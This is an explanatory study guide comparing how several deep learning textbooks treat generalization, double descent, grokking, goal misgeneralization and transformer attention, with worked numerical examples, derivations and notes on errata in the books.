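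## Learning generalization from each book

A good optimizer only guarantees a low loss on the training data. Large networks usually have many parameter settings that fit those data equally well but give different outputs on other data, so how well a model generalizes depends on which setting training finds. Goodfellow's 2016 book treats generalization mainly as a matter of limiting what the model can represent. Later experiments showed that such limits explain much less than people thought, and the two newer books cover those experiments in different amounts of detail. Generalization matters for alignment because a model can pass every test its developers give it and still have learned something they did not intend.

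### Capacity, free lunches and regularization

*Machine Learning Basics*, chapter 5 of the 2016 book, defines *capacity* as a model's ability to fit a wide variety of functions. Its main example fits three polynomials to points from a quadratic curve. A straight line *underfits* because it cannot curve. A polynomial of degree 9 has more parameters than there are points and passes through all of them, but it *overfits*, with a deep valley between two points where the true curve has none. A quadratic generalizes well. In general, as capacity grows, training error falls steadily while test error falls and then rises in a U shape.

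One formal measure of capacity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a two-class model can label in every possible way. A straight line in the plane has a VC dimension of three, because it can split three points at the corners of a triangle however they are labelled, but it can't do this for any set of four. Statisticians have proved upper limits on the gap between training and test error, which grow with capacity and shrink with more data. Goodfellow and colleagues say these limits are often too loose to be useful for deep networks.

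They also cover the *no free lunch theorem*, the theorem that no learning method beats any other on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a model must label three inputs 0 or 1 and has seen the labels of two. Two of the eight possible labellings match what it has seen, and they disagree about the third input, so either guess is right half the time. Learning works in practice because real problems are not a random draw from all possible ones. Bishop and Bishop develop this further in section 9.1. They argue that nobody can learn from data alone because infinitely many functions fit any finite dataset, so a method needs some preference among them, called its *inductive bias*. A common one is a preference for smooth functions, whose outputs change little when the inputs change little.

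Goodfellow and colleagues define regularization as any change to a learning method meant to reduce test error but not training error. Their chapter 7 analyses the most common kind, weight decay, near a minimum of the loss. A penalty of strength λ multiplies each component of the solution by h/(h + λ), where h is the curvature in that direction. In the valley used earlier, where the curvatures are 100 and 1, a penalty of λ = 1 leaves the steep component at 99% of its size and the flat one at 50%. Weight decay therefore mostly shrinks the parts of the solution that the data barely determine. Stopping training early has a similar effect, and Bishop and Bishop include an exercise in which the reader shows that the number of steps times the learning rate plays the role of 1/λ.

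Chapter 7 of the 2016 book already says that the best model in practice is almost always a large one with suitable regularization, and Bishop and Bishop agree, so none of this is advice to use small models.

### Deriving bias and variance

The U-shaped curve has a more precise basis in the *bias–variance decomposition*. Fix one input, and let μ be the true average output there. An observed output is y = μ + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ². A model trained on a random dataset predicts f, and f̄ is the average of f over all datasets of the same size. The error then has three parts:

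f − y = (f − f̄) + (f̄ − μ) − ε

Squaring this gives three squares and three cross terms. Averaging over datasets and noise removes all the cross terms, because f − f̄ and ε both average to zero, f̄ − μ is a constant, and the noise in a new test example is independent of the training data. This leaves

E[(f − y)²] = E[(f − f̄)²] + (f̄ − μ)² + σ²

The first term is the *variance*, or how much predictions change from one training set to another. The second is the square of the *bias*, which is how far the average prediction is from the truth. The third is noise that no model can remove.

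For example, suppose μ = 4 and σ² = 1, and four equally likely training sets produce predictions of 2, 3, 3 and 4. The average prediction is 3, so the squared bias is 1. The variance is 0.5, and the expected squared error is 2.5.

Prince's derivation of the bias-variance decomposition, in section 8.2, is the easiest to follow, although he labels the squared bias term "bias". Goodfellow and colleagues state a version for parameter estimates, with no noise term, and do not work through the algebra.

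Bishop and Bishop derive the bias-variance decomposition in section 4.3 and illustrate it with an experiment. They drew 100 datasets of 25 points from a noisy sine curve and fitted a 25-parameter model to each, using several strengths of weight decay. Weak weight decay produced curves that varied widely but averaged close to the sine, while strong weight decay produced similar curves that missed it. The sum of squared bias and variance was lowest at a weight decay strength of λ ≈ 1.5, close to the value that gave the lowest error on 1,000 test points. They warn that the decomposition has limited practical value, since anyone who had 100 datasets would do better to combine them.

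The book's example uses a model with 25 parameters and 25 data points. In later experiments, test error was worst when these two numbers were equal, and only the weight decay hides this in the book's example.

### Random labels

*Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017) showed that capacity cannot explain why networks generalize. Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. A small version of the Inception image network, with about 1.6 million parameters, still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. Its test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network reached about 86% on test images without weight decay or any other explicit regularization. Adding weight decay and randomly cropped images raised this to only 89%.

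The network had the same capacity in every run, so any upper limit on the generalization gap that depends only on capacity must be at least 90 points, the gap in the random-label run. A limit that loose can't explain the 86%.

The paper first appeared in November 2016, the month Goodfellow's book came out. Prince describes the experiment in chapter 20, but mainly as evidence about why networks are easy to train. Bishop and Bishop cite the paper in passing, so readers of either book must work out what the experiment means for capacity. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a section of *Dive into Deep Learning*, states the puzzle more directly: networks that can fit every training example belong at the far right of the U-shaped curve, where, according to classical theory, only regularization can improve them.

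### Double descent

In *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off*, Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal (2019) studied models beyond the right-hand end of the U. In one experiment, they trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the number of hidden units. Test error peaked at about 50 hidden units, where the network has about 40,000 parameters, or one for each of the ten outputs on each image. It fell again in larger networks. They called this pattern *double descent*, and called the point where a model can just fit its training data the *interpolation threshold*.

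In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun, Bansal and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in modern networks. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, at widths from 1 to its standard 64. With 15% of the CIFAR-10 training labels wrong, test error peaked at a width of about 10. According to OpenAI's summary, *Deep double descent*, the peak also appears in transformers, and in all these networks it occurs when training uses no early stopping or regularization.

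In the same experiments, a large enough network's test error could fall, rise and fall again during a single long training run. For translation transformers of certain intermediate sizes, raising the number of training examples from 4,000 to 18,000 increased test error. Nakkiran and colleagues related these results to *effective model complexity*, the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit almost perfectly. They expect these increases in test error when this number is close to the size of the training set.

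Bishop and Bishop reprint plots from this work in section 9.3.2 and describe them well. Prince ran his own experiment on 10,000 examples from MNIST-1D, a synthetic dataset where each example is a list of 40 numbers. With correct labels, test error kept falling as the network grew. With 15% of the labels randomized, test error rose near the threshold and then fell below its earlier minimum. Prince's experiment is more useful to a self-learner because it shows that double descent depends on the data as well as the network, and readers can repeat it in a notebook.

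### Double descent with 40 data points

Double descent also appears in ordinary least squares, where most of it can be calculated exactly. Suppose there are n = 40 training examples, each with p independent Gaussian features of variance 1. The output is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance 1. The true weights, β, have a squared length of 4, spread evenly over the first 20 features, and any remaining features have zero weight.

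When p is at least 20 and below 39, the least-squares estimate is

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the training inputs. The estimate equals β plus an error of (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε, and the expected squared length of this error is the average sum of the diagonal entries of (XᵀX)⁻¹. For Gaussian features, that is p/(n − p − 1). It is also the variance term in the test error, because the features are independent and have variance 1.

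When p is above 40, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly. A natural choice is the shortest one, β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. The same calculation with n and p swapped gives a variance of n/(p − n − 1) for p above 41. But 40 examples span only 40 of the p directions, and the shortest solution has no component in the others. On average, this leaves out a fraction 1 − n/p of the squared length of β, so the squared bias is 4(1 − 40/p).

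| Features p | Variance | Squared bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 3.00 | 3.59 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 38 | 38.00 | 0 | 38.00 |
| 42 | 40.00 | 0.19 | 40.19 |
| 80 | 1.03 | 2.00 | 3.03 |
| 400 | 0.11 | 3.60 | 3.71 |

The noise in the test outputs adds 1 to every row. With five features, the 15 useful features left out cause the bias and also act as extra noise. At p = 39, 40 and 41, the expected variance is infinite.

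The peak in test error comes from directions in which the 40 training inputs hardly vary. With 38 features, fitting the noise takes huge weights in those directions. With 80 features, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the one with the smallest norm avoids the huge weights.

The second descent reaches its lowest point, about 3.02, near p = 82. That is almost three times the error at p = 20, because the shortest solution discards about half of the signal. As p grows further, the error approaches 4, the error from always predicting zero. Very large models do best when the signal is spread thinly over many features. If it is spread evenly over 400 features, no model with fewer than 40 does better than predicting zero, while the model with all 400 brings the error down to 3.71.

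The example also contradicts Goodfellow and colleagues' claim in the 2016 book that expected test error can never increase with more training examples. With 42 features, the sum of variance and squared bias rises from 3.05 with 20 training examples to 40.19 with 40. Their claim holds for a method that can ignore some of its data, but not for this one.

Weight decay removes most of the peak. At p = 40, adding ten times the squared length of the weights to the sum of squared errors reduces the value from infinity to roughly 1.6.

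A learner can check the formulas with a short simulation, ideally starting at p = 30, where the variance should be 3.33. At p = 38 and p = 42, rare datasets produce errors so large that even averages over thousands of runs are unreliable.

### Why training finds a good solution

Prince explains the peak much as above, and illustrates it with curves that must bend sharply to pass through every point. He explains the second descent by saying that a larger model can join the points more smoothly. He adds that this ability does not explain why training finds a smooth curve, and suggests that the initial weights or the training algorithm may favour smoothness. Bishop and Bishop spend a single sentence on the cause, attributing the effect to the implicit biases of stochastic gradient descent.

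For least squares, gradient descent is known to reach the exact fit with the smallest weight norm if the weights start at zero and training converges. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights stay in the span of those inputs. This requires no randomness, and Prince's double descent experiment also used the full dataset at every step, so small-batch noise cannot be essential to double descent.

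A solution with small weights can still generalize badly. The degree-9 polynomial in *Machine Learning Basics* had the smallest weight norm of any exact fit, and it overfitted badly. Small weights help only if they produce sensible functions with the chosen features.

Prince's section 9.2 covers a different kind of *implicit regularization*, which comes from taking steps of finite size. Gradient descent with learning rate α approximately follows the smooth downhill path of a modified loss:

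L + (α/4)‖∇L‖²

The added term penalizes points where the loss is steep. For the loss ½kx² with αk = 0.1, one step multiplies x by 0.9. Following the original loss smoothly for the same time multiplies x by 0.9048, while following the modified loss multiplies it by 0.9003. Stochastic gradient descent also penalizes disagreement between the gradients of different batches. In a test with 4,000 training examples, Prince found better generalization with larger learning rates and with smaller batches, as these penalties would suggest.

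Prince says only that the two penalties may explain the improvement. Both are zero wherever the model fits every example exactly, so they can change the path that training takes but cannot favor one exact fit over another. Prince derives this effect properly, but it does not answer the question he left open about double descent.

### Grokking

Sometimes a network starts to generalize well long after it has fitted the training data. Power, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2022) called this *grokking*. In their best-known example, a small transformer learned division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96, from half of all possible problems. It answered almost all the training problems correctly within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million steps to do as well on the rest. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most other changes they tried.

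Prince reports an explanation of grokking by Liu and colleagues based on the size of the weights. If the weights start too large, the network fits the training points but its output varies wildly between them. Weight decay or implicit regularization slowly shrinks the weights until they reach a range where networks generalize well. This explanation suggests when grokking should happen, but not what the network has learned.

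Nanda, Chan, Lieberum and colleagues (2023) worked that out for one case, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. By examining its weights and activations, they found that it turned each number a into an angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/113, and combined the angles with identities such as

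cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The network then scored each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. For 100 + 20, the correct answer is 7, because the angles repeat every 113. The network used several values of w, so a wrong answer that scored well on one would score badly on the others.

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the network's method, they could remove either the angle-based part of the computation or everything else, and measure the loss at each stage of training. The network first memorized the training pairs, then gradually built up the angle method over thousands of passes through the data, while test accuracy stayed low. Test accuracy jumped when weight decay later removed the memorized answers. This gradual build-up is encouraging for people who hope to detect sudden changes in behaviour early, but Nanda and colleagues had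 to understand the finished network before they knew what to measure, and their task was far simpler than language.

### Lottery tickets

Chapter 20 also discusses whether networks need so many parameters once training is over. Frankle and Carbin (2019) trained a network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values, and trained again. The smaller network often did as well as the full one, but not if the remaining weights got new random starting values. Their *lottery ticket hypothesis* is that a large network contains small subnetworks that happen to start with good values.

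Prince reports that this method removed 98.5% of the weights of VGG-19, an image network, on CIFAR-10 without much loss of performance. He gives the original size as 138 million parameters, but the CIFAR-10 version had about 20 million. The pruned network therefore kept about 300,000, or six for every training image, so he is still right that even the winning tickets have more parameters than training examples. But the experiments do not show why a particular set of starting values works well, and finding the ticket requires training the large network first.

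### Are these effects special to deep learning?

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Wilson argues that the way neural networks generalize is neither mysterious nor unique to them. He reproduces double descent with simple linear models, along with *benign overfitting*, in which a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts well. He explains both by a *soft inductive bias*, meaning that the model can represent almost any function but is biased toward simpler ones among those that fit the data. On this view, the number of parameters is the wrong measure of a model's complexity.

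Wilson relies on older theory that does not count parameters. In one simple version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples and K is the number of bits needed to describe the trained model, in a code chosen before seeing the data. With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a model that compresses to 10,000 bits, test error is at most 26 percentage points above training error. A model that has memorized 50,000 random ten-way labels usually needs at least 166,000 bits, which pushes the limit above 100%. The same formula therefore gives a useful guarantee for a network that has found a compact pattern and none for one that has memorized noise, even if both have the same number of parameters.

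Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin took an opposing view in their earlier paper *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint* (2021), writing that a "fundamentally new principle appears to be at work". The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) take a position in between. They describe about 95% of double descent as understood, but treat the question of when fitting noise is harmless as a major open problem beyond least squares. There is also a practical objection that saying a network prefers simple functions does not identify which functions count as simple for a particular transformer. An alignment researcher would need to know this to predict the transformer's behaviour.

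Wilson is right about double descent, since the 40-point example contains no neural network. The bias–variance decomposition is also still valid, because it is an identity that holds at every model size. It was wrong to assume that variance keeps growing with the number of parameters. In the table, it falls from 40 at 42 features to 0.11 at 400. Error curves don't always have two descents, either. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) cites later work by Belkin and colleagues that found curves with any number of peaks, depending on the data and the learning method. Wilson accepts that deep learning is unusual in other ways, such as its ability to learn useful features from data.

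### When the data change

All the test errors so far come from data like the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues clearly state the assumption that training and test examples are independent draws from the same probability distribution. Under this assumption, a test set can measure a model's error very precisely. If a model gets 2% of 10,000 test examples wrong, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.3 percentage points either side. But that interval doesn't apply to examples from a different source.

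In the notes to chapter 8, Prince describes three ways the data can change after training. The inputs can change, as when a model trained on daytime photographs is given night-time ones. The frequency of each answer can change, as when a rare disease becomes common. The right answer for the same input can also change. In chapter 20, he adds that networks differing only in their random seed can behave very differently on corrupted data.

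These categories describe how the data change, but not how a model will respond to the change. Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. They trained the agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, and it learned to play well. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

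The agent had kept its skills but used them for the wrong goal, a failure called *goal misgeneralization*. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had produced the same rewards throughout training. They would also have produced the same rewards on any new level with the coin at the far right, so a conventional test set could not have revealed the problem. In Prince's terms, only the inputs had changed, but an error rate alone would not distinguish an agent that had lost its skills from one that was using them to pursue a different goal.

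Placing the coin at random in a small percentage of the training levels made the failure much rarer. This fix was easy because the researchers already knew which two goals to tell apart. Developers of a language model may not know which unintended goals fit the training data as well as the intended one, so they cannot be sure which situations to test.

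## Learning attention and transformers from each book

When tests cannot show which of several goals a model has learned, researchers can look for the answer in its internal computations, which in most language models are those of a transformer. Goodfellow and colleagues published too early to cover transformers. Prince gives them a long chapter, as do Bishop and Bishop (2024) in *Transformers*. It is chapter 12 in both books, but the two versions swap rows and columns, and interpretability papers rearrange the same equations again, so a self-learner has to learn the same mechanism in three notations.

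### Attention in 2016

*Neural Machine Translation*, section 12.4.5 of the 2016 book, has about a page on attention. In the translation systems it describes, one network reads the source sentence and a second network writes the translation. The first network produces a feature vector h⁽ᵗ⁾ for each source word. Each time the second network writes a word, it works from a weighted average of these vectors:

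c = Σₜ α⁽ᵗ⁾h⁽ᵗ⁾

Another part of the system gives each source position a relevance score. The *softmax* function turns the scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To write "red" when translating the French "pomme rouge", for example, the system might put a weight of 0.1 on "pomme" and 0.9 on "rouge".

Picking one position directly would take less computation, but gradient descent cannot train a choice that jumps from one position to another. It can train an average, because an average changes smoothly as the scores change. This explanation is as good now as it was in 2016, and the page is still a gentle introduction.

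The transformer doesn't use the earlier networks that read and wrote one word at a time. It uses *self-attention*, which applies the weighted average within a single text, at every position and in every layer. It also computes the scores differently. Readers have to learn the rest from the newer books.

### One output, worked by hand

Bishop and Bishop start with a version of self-attention that has no learned parameters, in which the score for two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. They then add a single learned matrix and point out that the scores are still symmetric. "Tool" would score as highly for "chisel" as "chisel" does for "tool", although every chisel is a tool and most tools are not chisels. Using separate matrices for the two tokens fixes this. Prince presents the separate matrices from the start, which is quicker but makes it less clear why they are needed.

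In the finished version, each token's vector x produces three new vectors:

- a *query*, q = Ωq x, which represents what the token is looking for
- a *key*, k = Ωk x, which other tokens' queries are compared with
- a *value*, v = Ωv x, which goes into the weighted average

The terms "query", "key" and "value" come from information retrieval. Bishop and Bishop compare the query to what a viewer wants to watch, the keys to descriptions of films, and the values to the films themselves.

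Three tokens with two-dimensional vectors are enough to show the calculation. Let the matrices be

```
Ωq = [1  1]    Ωk = [1  0]    Ωv = [0  2]
     [0  1]         [0  1]         [1  0]
```

| Token | Vector | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

The output for token 3 takes four steps:

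1. The dot products of its query (2, 1) with the three keys are 2, 1 and 3.
2. Dividing by √2, the square root of the length of the keys, gives 1.414, 0.707 and 2.121.
3. The exponentials are 4.11, 2.03 and 8.34. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.284, 0.140 and 0.576.
4. The weighted average of the values is 0.284 × (0, 1) + 0.140 × (2, 0) + 0.576 × (2, 1) = (1.432, 0.860).

The scores are not symmetric. Token 3's query has a score of 2 with token 1's key, but token 1's query has a score of 1 with token 3's key.

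The second step, scaling, prevents very uneven weights. If the components of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has a variance equal to the number of components. Bishop and Bishop ask readers to prove this in Exercise 12.4. GPT-3's keys have 128 components, so a typical dot product is about √128, or 11.3. Without scaling, a key that scored 11.3 would get about 80,000 times the weight of a key that scored 0. With scaling, it gets 2.7 times the weight.

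Prince's Problem 12.4 shows why uneven attention weights hinder training. It asks for all 25 derivatives of a softmax with inputs −3, 1, 100, 5 and −1. Every one is practically zero, so gradient descent barely changes the parameters that produce those inputs.

### Masking and next-token prediction

A language model writes the probability of a text as a product, with one factor for each token given the tokens before it:

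P(t₁, t₂, t₃) = P(t₁) P(t₂ | t₁) P(t₃ | t₁, t₂)

The training loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these factors. A transformer computes all of them in a single pass, which makes training efficient. But if a position had access to later tokens, the network could copy the next token instead of learning to predict it.

*Masked* or *causal* attention prevents this by setting the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. In the example, token 1's output is then its own value, (0, 1). Token 2 has equal scores of 1 for itself and token 1, so its output is the average of the two values, (1, 0.5). Token 3 is the last token, so its output stays the same. Without the mask, token 1's output would be about (1.20, 0.80), which contains information about later tokens.

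Bishop and Bishop are clearer about how the inputs line up with the targets. They put a special start token in front of the text, which shifts every input one place to the right, so the target at each position is the next token. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

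To generate text, a program picks a token from the final distribution, adds it to the input and runs the model again. Always picking the most probable token, called greedy decoding, may not produce the most probable text. Bishop and Bishop's Exercise 12.15 is meant to show this, but its four printed probabilities add up to only 0.75. The exercise works if the sequences AA and AB each have probability 0.3, BA has zero and BB has 0.4. Greedy decoding then starts with A, which has a total probability of 0.6, and ends with a sequence of probability 0.3 instead of BB.

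Both chapters also cover two other designs. BERT and similar *encoders* use no causal mask and learn to fill in hidden words. *Encoder–decoder* models add cross-attention, in which the queries come from one text and the keys and values from another, much as in the 2016 translation systems. Readers mainly interested in chatbots can leave these two designs for later.

### Rows, columns and code

Prince stores each token's vector as a column. With the mask, the example's values, attention weights and outputs are

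```
    V               A                output
[0  2  2]   [1  0.5  0.284]   [0  1.0  1.432]
[1  0  1] × [0  0.5  0.140] = [1  0.5  0.860]
            [0  0    0.576]
```

Bishop and Bishop store each token's vector as a row, so every matrix is transposed and the order of multiplication is reversed:

```
         A               V         output
[1      0      0    ]   [0  1]   [0      1    ]
[0.5    0.5    0    ] × [2  0] = [1.0    0.5  ]
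[0.284  0.140  0.576]   [2  1]   [1.432  0.860]
```

The standard notation for interpretability work comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) and mixes the two conventions. The weight matrices multiply column vectors from the left, as in Prince, but each row of the attention matrix belongs to one query, as in Bishop and Bishop.

In the table, D is the length of a token's vector, N the number of tokens and d the length of a query or key.

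| | Prince | Bishop and Bishop | Elhage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | X, size D × N | X, size N × D | xᵢ, one vector per token |
| Query weights | Ωq, size d × D | W(q), size D × d | WQ, size d × D |
| Queries | Ωq X | X W(q) | WQ xᵢ |
| Scores before scaling | KᵀQ | QKᵀ | xᵀ WQᵀ WK x |
| Softmax applies to | each column | each row | each row |
| Weight of token m in output n | a[xₘ, xₙ] | aₙₘ | Aₙₘ |
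| Zeros from the mask | below the diagonal | above the diagonal | above the diagonal |
| Matrix that combines the heads | Ωc | W(o) | WO |

Prince breaks his own convention once, in his description of BERT. He gives the size of the query, key and value matrices as 1024 × 64, but his equations require 64 × 1024.

PyTorch also mixes the two conventions. Its tensors usually store tokens as rows, as in Bishop and Bishop, but its linear layers store weights in Prince's orientation and transpose them when they multiply. TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library, stores weights in Bishop and Bishop's orientation. It is worth checking which convention applies before coding a small transformer, because a square weight matrix used in the wrong orientation produces wrong numbers without an error message. Running the three-token example exposes this mistake, since two of its matrices are not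 symmetric.

### Word order

Self-attention by itself doesn't account for token order. If tokens 1 and 2 of the example swap places, token 3's output is still (1.432, 0.860). Both books describe the same fix, which is to add a different vector to the input at each position. They cover fixed vectors made of sine and cosine waves and vectors that the model learns. Prince notes that GPT-3 and BERT use learned vectors. Bishop and Bishop warn that learned vectors do not extend to texts longer than those in training.

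The wave version has a property that matters for newer models. For a wave of frequency ω, position n gets the pair (sin ωn, cos ωn). Moving k places along gives

sin ω(n + k) = cos ωk sin ωn + sin ωk cos ωn

cos ω(n + k) = cos ωk cos ωn − sin ωk sin ωn

The multipliers cos ωk and sin ωk depend on the distance k but not on the starting position n, so moving k places rotates the pair by the same angle anywhere in the text. This makes it easy for a model to learn patterns such as "two words back". Bishop and Bishop set this proof as Exercise 12.10.

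Both books have an exercise showing that reordering the inputs to self-attention simply reorders the outputs. This is true only without the causal mask. With the mask, swapping tokens 1 and 2 changes the output vectors for both, so later layers can pick up some information about order even without position vectors.

### Layers and the residual stream

A transformer layer has two parts. Attention combines information from different positions, and then a small feedforward network processes the vector at each position separately, using the same weights everywhere. Each part adds its output to its input instead of replacing it:

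Z = X + Attention(Norm(X))

X̃ = Z + Feedforward(Norm(Z))

Norm is *layer normalization*, which subtracts the mean of a vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues call the running total at each position the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the attention and feedforward parts have added.

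These equations use *pre-norm*, in which each part normalizes its own input but not the running total. Prince gives only the older version, which normalizes the total after every addition. Each normalization rescales everything added before it, so the final vector is not a plain sum. Bishop and Bishop give both versions, and their pre-norm equations are the ones to learn for interpretability.

In the August 2024 PDF, Prince also writes that layer normalization uses statistics across the tokens in a sequence, but standard transformers normalize each token's vector separately. In a language model, using statistics from the whole sequence would leak information about later tokens, which the mask is meant to hide.

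Bishop and Bishop make a different mistake when they explain why a layer needs a feedforward network. They write that attention outputs must lie in the subspace spanned by the input vectors. In the masked example, token 1 has access only to the vector (1, 0), but its output is (0, 1) because the value matrix Ωv changes the direction. Their claim holds for the simpler attention at the start of the chapter, which has no value matrix. They need only the weaker argument that the outputs are a linear function of the inputs once the attention weights are fixed, so a model needs another source of nonlinearity.

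A transformer's parameters are easy to count, and a reader who can count them probably has a good picture of the whole network. In each layer, the query, key, value and output matrices usually have 4D² entries across all heads, where D is the embedding dimension. The feedforward network usually has a hidden layer of size 4D, so its two matrices have 8D² entries. GPT-3 has 96 layers and D = 12,288, so 12 × 12,288² × 96 gives 174 billion parameters, close to the official 175 billion. Bishop and Bishop's Exercise 12.16 asks for the same kind of count for BERT-Large, which has about 340 million.

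### Separate heads in place of one long vector

An attention *head* is a single set of queries, keys and values, and a layer usually runs many heads in parallel. GPT-3 has 96 in each layer. Bishop and Bishop explain that one head would have to average over different patterns in the text, such as those for tense and vocabulary. Prince more cautiously mentions a suggestion that extra heads protect against bad starting weights, and cites work in which researchers removed most heads after training without much harm.

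Both books describe joining the outputs of the attention heads end to end and multiplying the result by an output matrix. Interpretability papers use an equivalent description, in which each head adds its own contribution to the residual stream.

To prove this in Bishop and Bishop's notation, let Hₕ be the output of head h, with one row for each token. Placing these matrices side by side gives a wide matrix C, and the layer's output is Y = CW, where W is the output matrix. Each entry of Y is

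Yₙᵢ = Σⱼ Cₙⱼ Wⱼᵢ

where j runs over all the columns of C. The first columns come from head 1, the next from head 2, and so on. Cut W into matching blocks of rows, W₁, W₂ and so on, and group the terms by head:

Yₙᵢ = Σₕ Σᵣ (Hₕ)ₙᵣ (Wₕ)ᵣᵢ = Σₕ (HₕWₕ)ₙᵢ

Here r runs over the columns of a single head. This holds for every entry, so

Y = H₁W₁ + H₂W₂ + …

For example, suppose two heads output the single numbers 2 and 3 for some token, and the rows of W are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying the joined vector (2, 3) by W gives (5, 3). Multiplying each head's output by its own row of W and adding the results gives 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1), which is also (5, 3).

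Elhage and colleagues derive the same result by splitting the output matrix. They add that joining the heads first is more efficient to compute, which explains why textbooks and code do it that way.

Prince does not take this step in his text or in any of the chapter's ten problems. Bishop and Bishop mention it at the end of section 12.1.6 and set the proof as Exercise 12.5, with three stars. Unfortunately, the exercise has a misprint. It asks readers to show that

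Y = Σₕ HₕXW⁽ʰ⁾

where W⁽ʰ⁾ is the head's value matrix times its block of the output matrix. If Hₕ is the head's output, as the exercise states, HₕX usually cannot be computed because the sizes do not match. The formula is correct if Hₕ is replaced by the head's N × N matrix of attention weights.

### The query-key and output-value products

Once the heads are separate, each has two main jobs. It decides how much weight each earlier token gets, and it determines what that token contributes. Elhage and colleagues describe each job with one product of matrices. The score that token n's query gives to token m's key is

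sₙₘ = xₙᵀ (WQᵀWK) xₘ

and token m adds the following to token n's residual stream:

Aₙₘ (WOWV) xₘ

WQᵀWK is the *query-key product*, and WOWV is the *output-value product*, with WO here standing for the head's own block of the output matrix. The equations leave out biases, layer normalization and the division by √d. In the three-token example, the query-key product is

```
ΩqᵀΩk = [1  0]
        [1  1]
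```

and x₃ᵀ(ΩqᵀΩk)x₁ is 2, the same score as before.

The product of the query and key matrices is more meaningful than either matrix alone, and so is the product of the value and output matrices. Doubling every query and halving every key leaves all the attention scores unchanged, so the size of a query isn't meaningful on its own. Likewise, doubling every value and halving the output matrix leaves the attention output unchanged.

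The products also have limited rank. In GPT-3, each is a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix of rank at most 128, so a head can use only a small part of the residual stream. Bishop and Bishop warn in Exercise 12.5 that replacing the output-value product with an unrestricted matrix would give a different model. They do not make this point about the query-key product.

The query-key product is the same matrix in Elhage and colleagues (WQᵀWK) and in Bishop and Bishop (W(q)W(k)ᵀ), but the output-value product WOWV in Elhage and colleagues is the transpose of W(v)W(o) in Bishop and Bishop.

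Elhage and colleagues used these products to study small transformers with attention but no feedforward layers. In one-layer models, they combined each product with the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. This produced large tables showing which earlier tokens a head gives weight to and which next tokens it then makes more likely.

The tables explained some odd mistakes. A head that raised the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also had to raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because a single head cannot represent which preposition goes with which noun. Its query-key product links "keep" with "in" and "at", and its output-value product separately links "keep" with "mind" and "bay".

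*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* describes pairs of heads in two-layer models that continue repeated sequences. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position. An *induction head* in the second layer then attends to positions whose preceding token matches the current one, and predicts that the token there will come next. If "Ralph Smith" appeared earlier and the text reaches "Ralph" again, the induction head makes "Smith" more likely. This works because the first head's output is still in the residual stream when the second head computes its keys.

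Elhage and colleagues later fixed a software bug that had affected one diagram. The two kinds of head were still linked, but more heads interacted than the diagram had shown. The larger limitation is that the 2021 paper made little progress on feedforward layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

Self-learners have to look beyond the three main books for a textbook treatment of this material. *Attention*, a chapter of the free *Dive into Deep Learning*, covers the residual stream, the two products, induction heads and newer ways of representing position. It also warns that attention weights show where a head reads from, but not what the head computes across layers.

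### What newer open-weight models do differently

Two reports from 2025 show how far the design has moved on. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss (August 2025) describes two models with downloadable weights, the larger of which has 117 billion parameters. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (May 2025), by Yang and colleagues, covers a family of models from Alibaba. The largest models in both families share the following features:

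- *Rotary positions*. The model rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, instead of adding a position vector to the input. Their dot product then depends only on the distance between them. With a rotation of 30 degrees per position, the query (2, 1) and the key (1, 0) from the example have a score of 0.13 at positions 3 and 1, and the same score at positions 103 and 101. Real models split queries and keys into many pairs of components, which rotate at different speeds.
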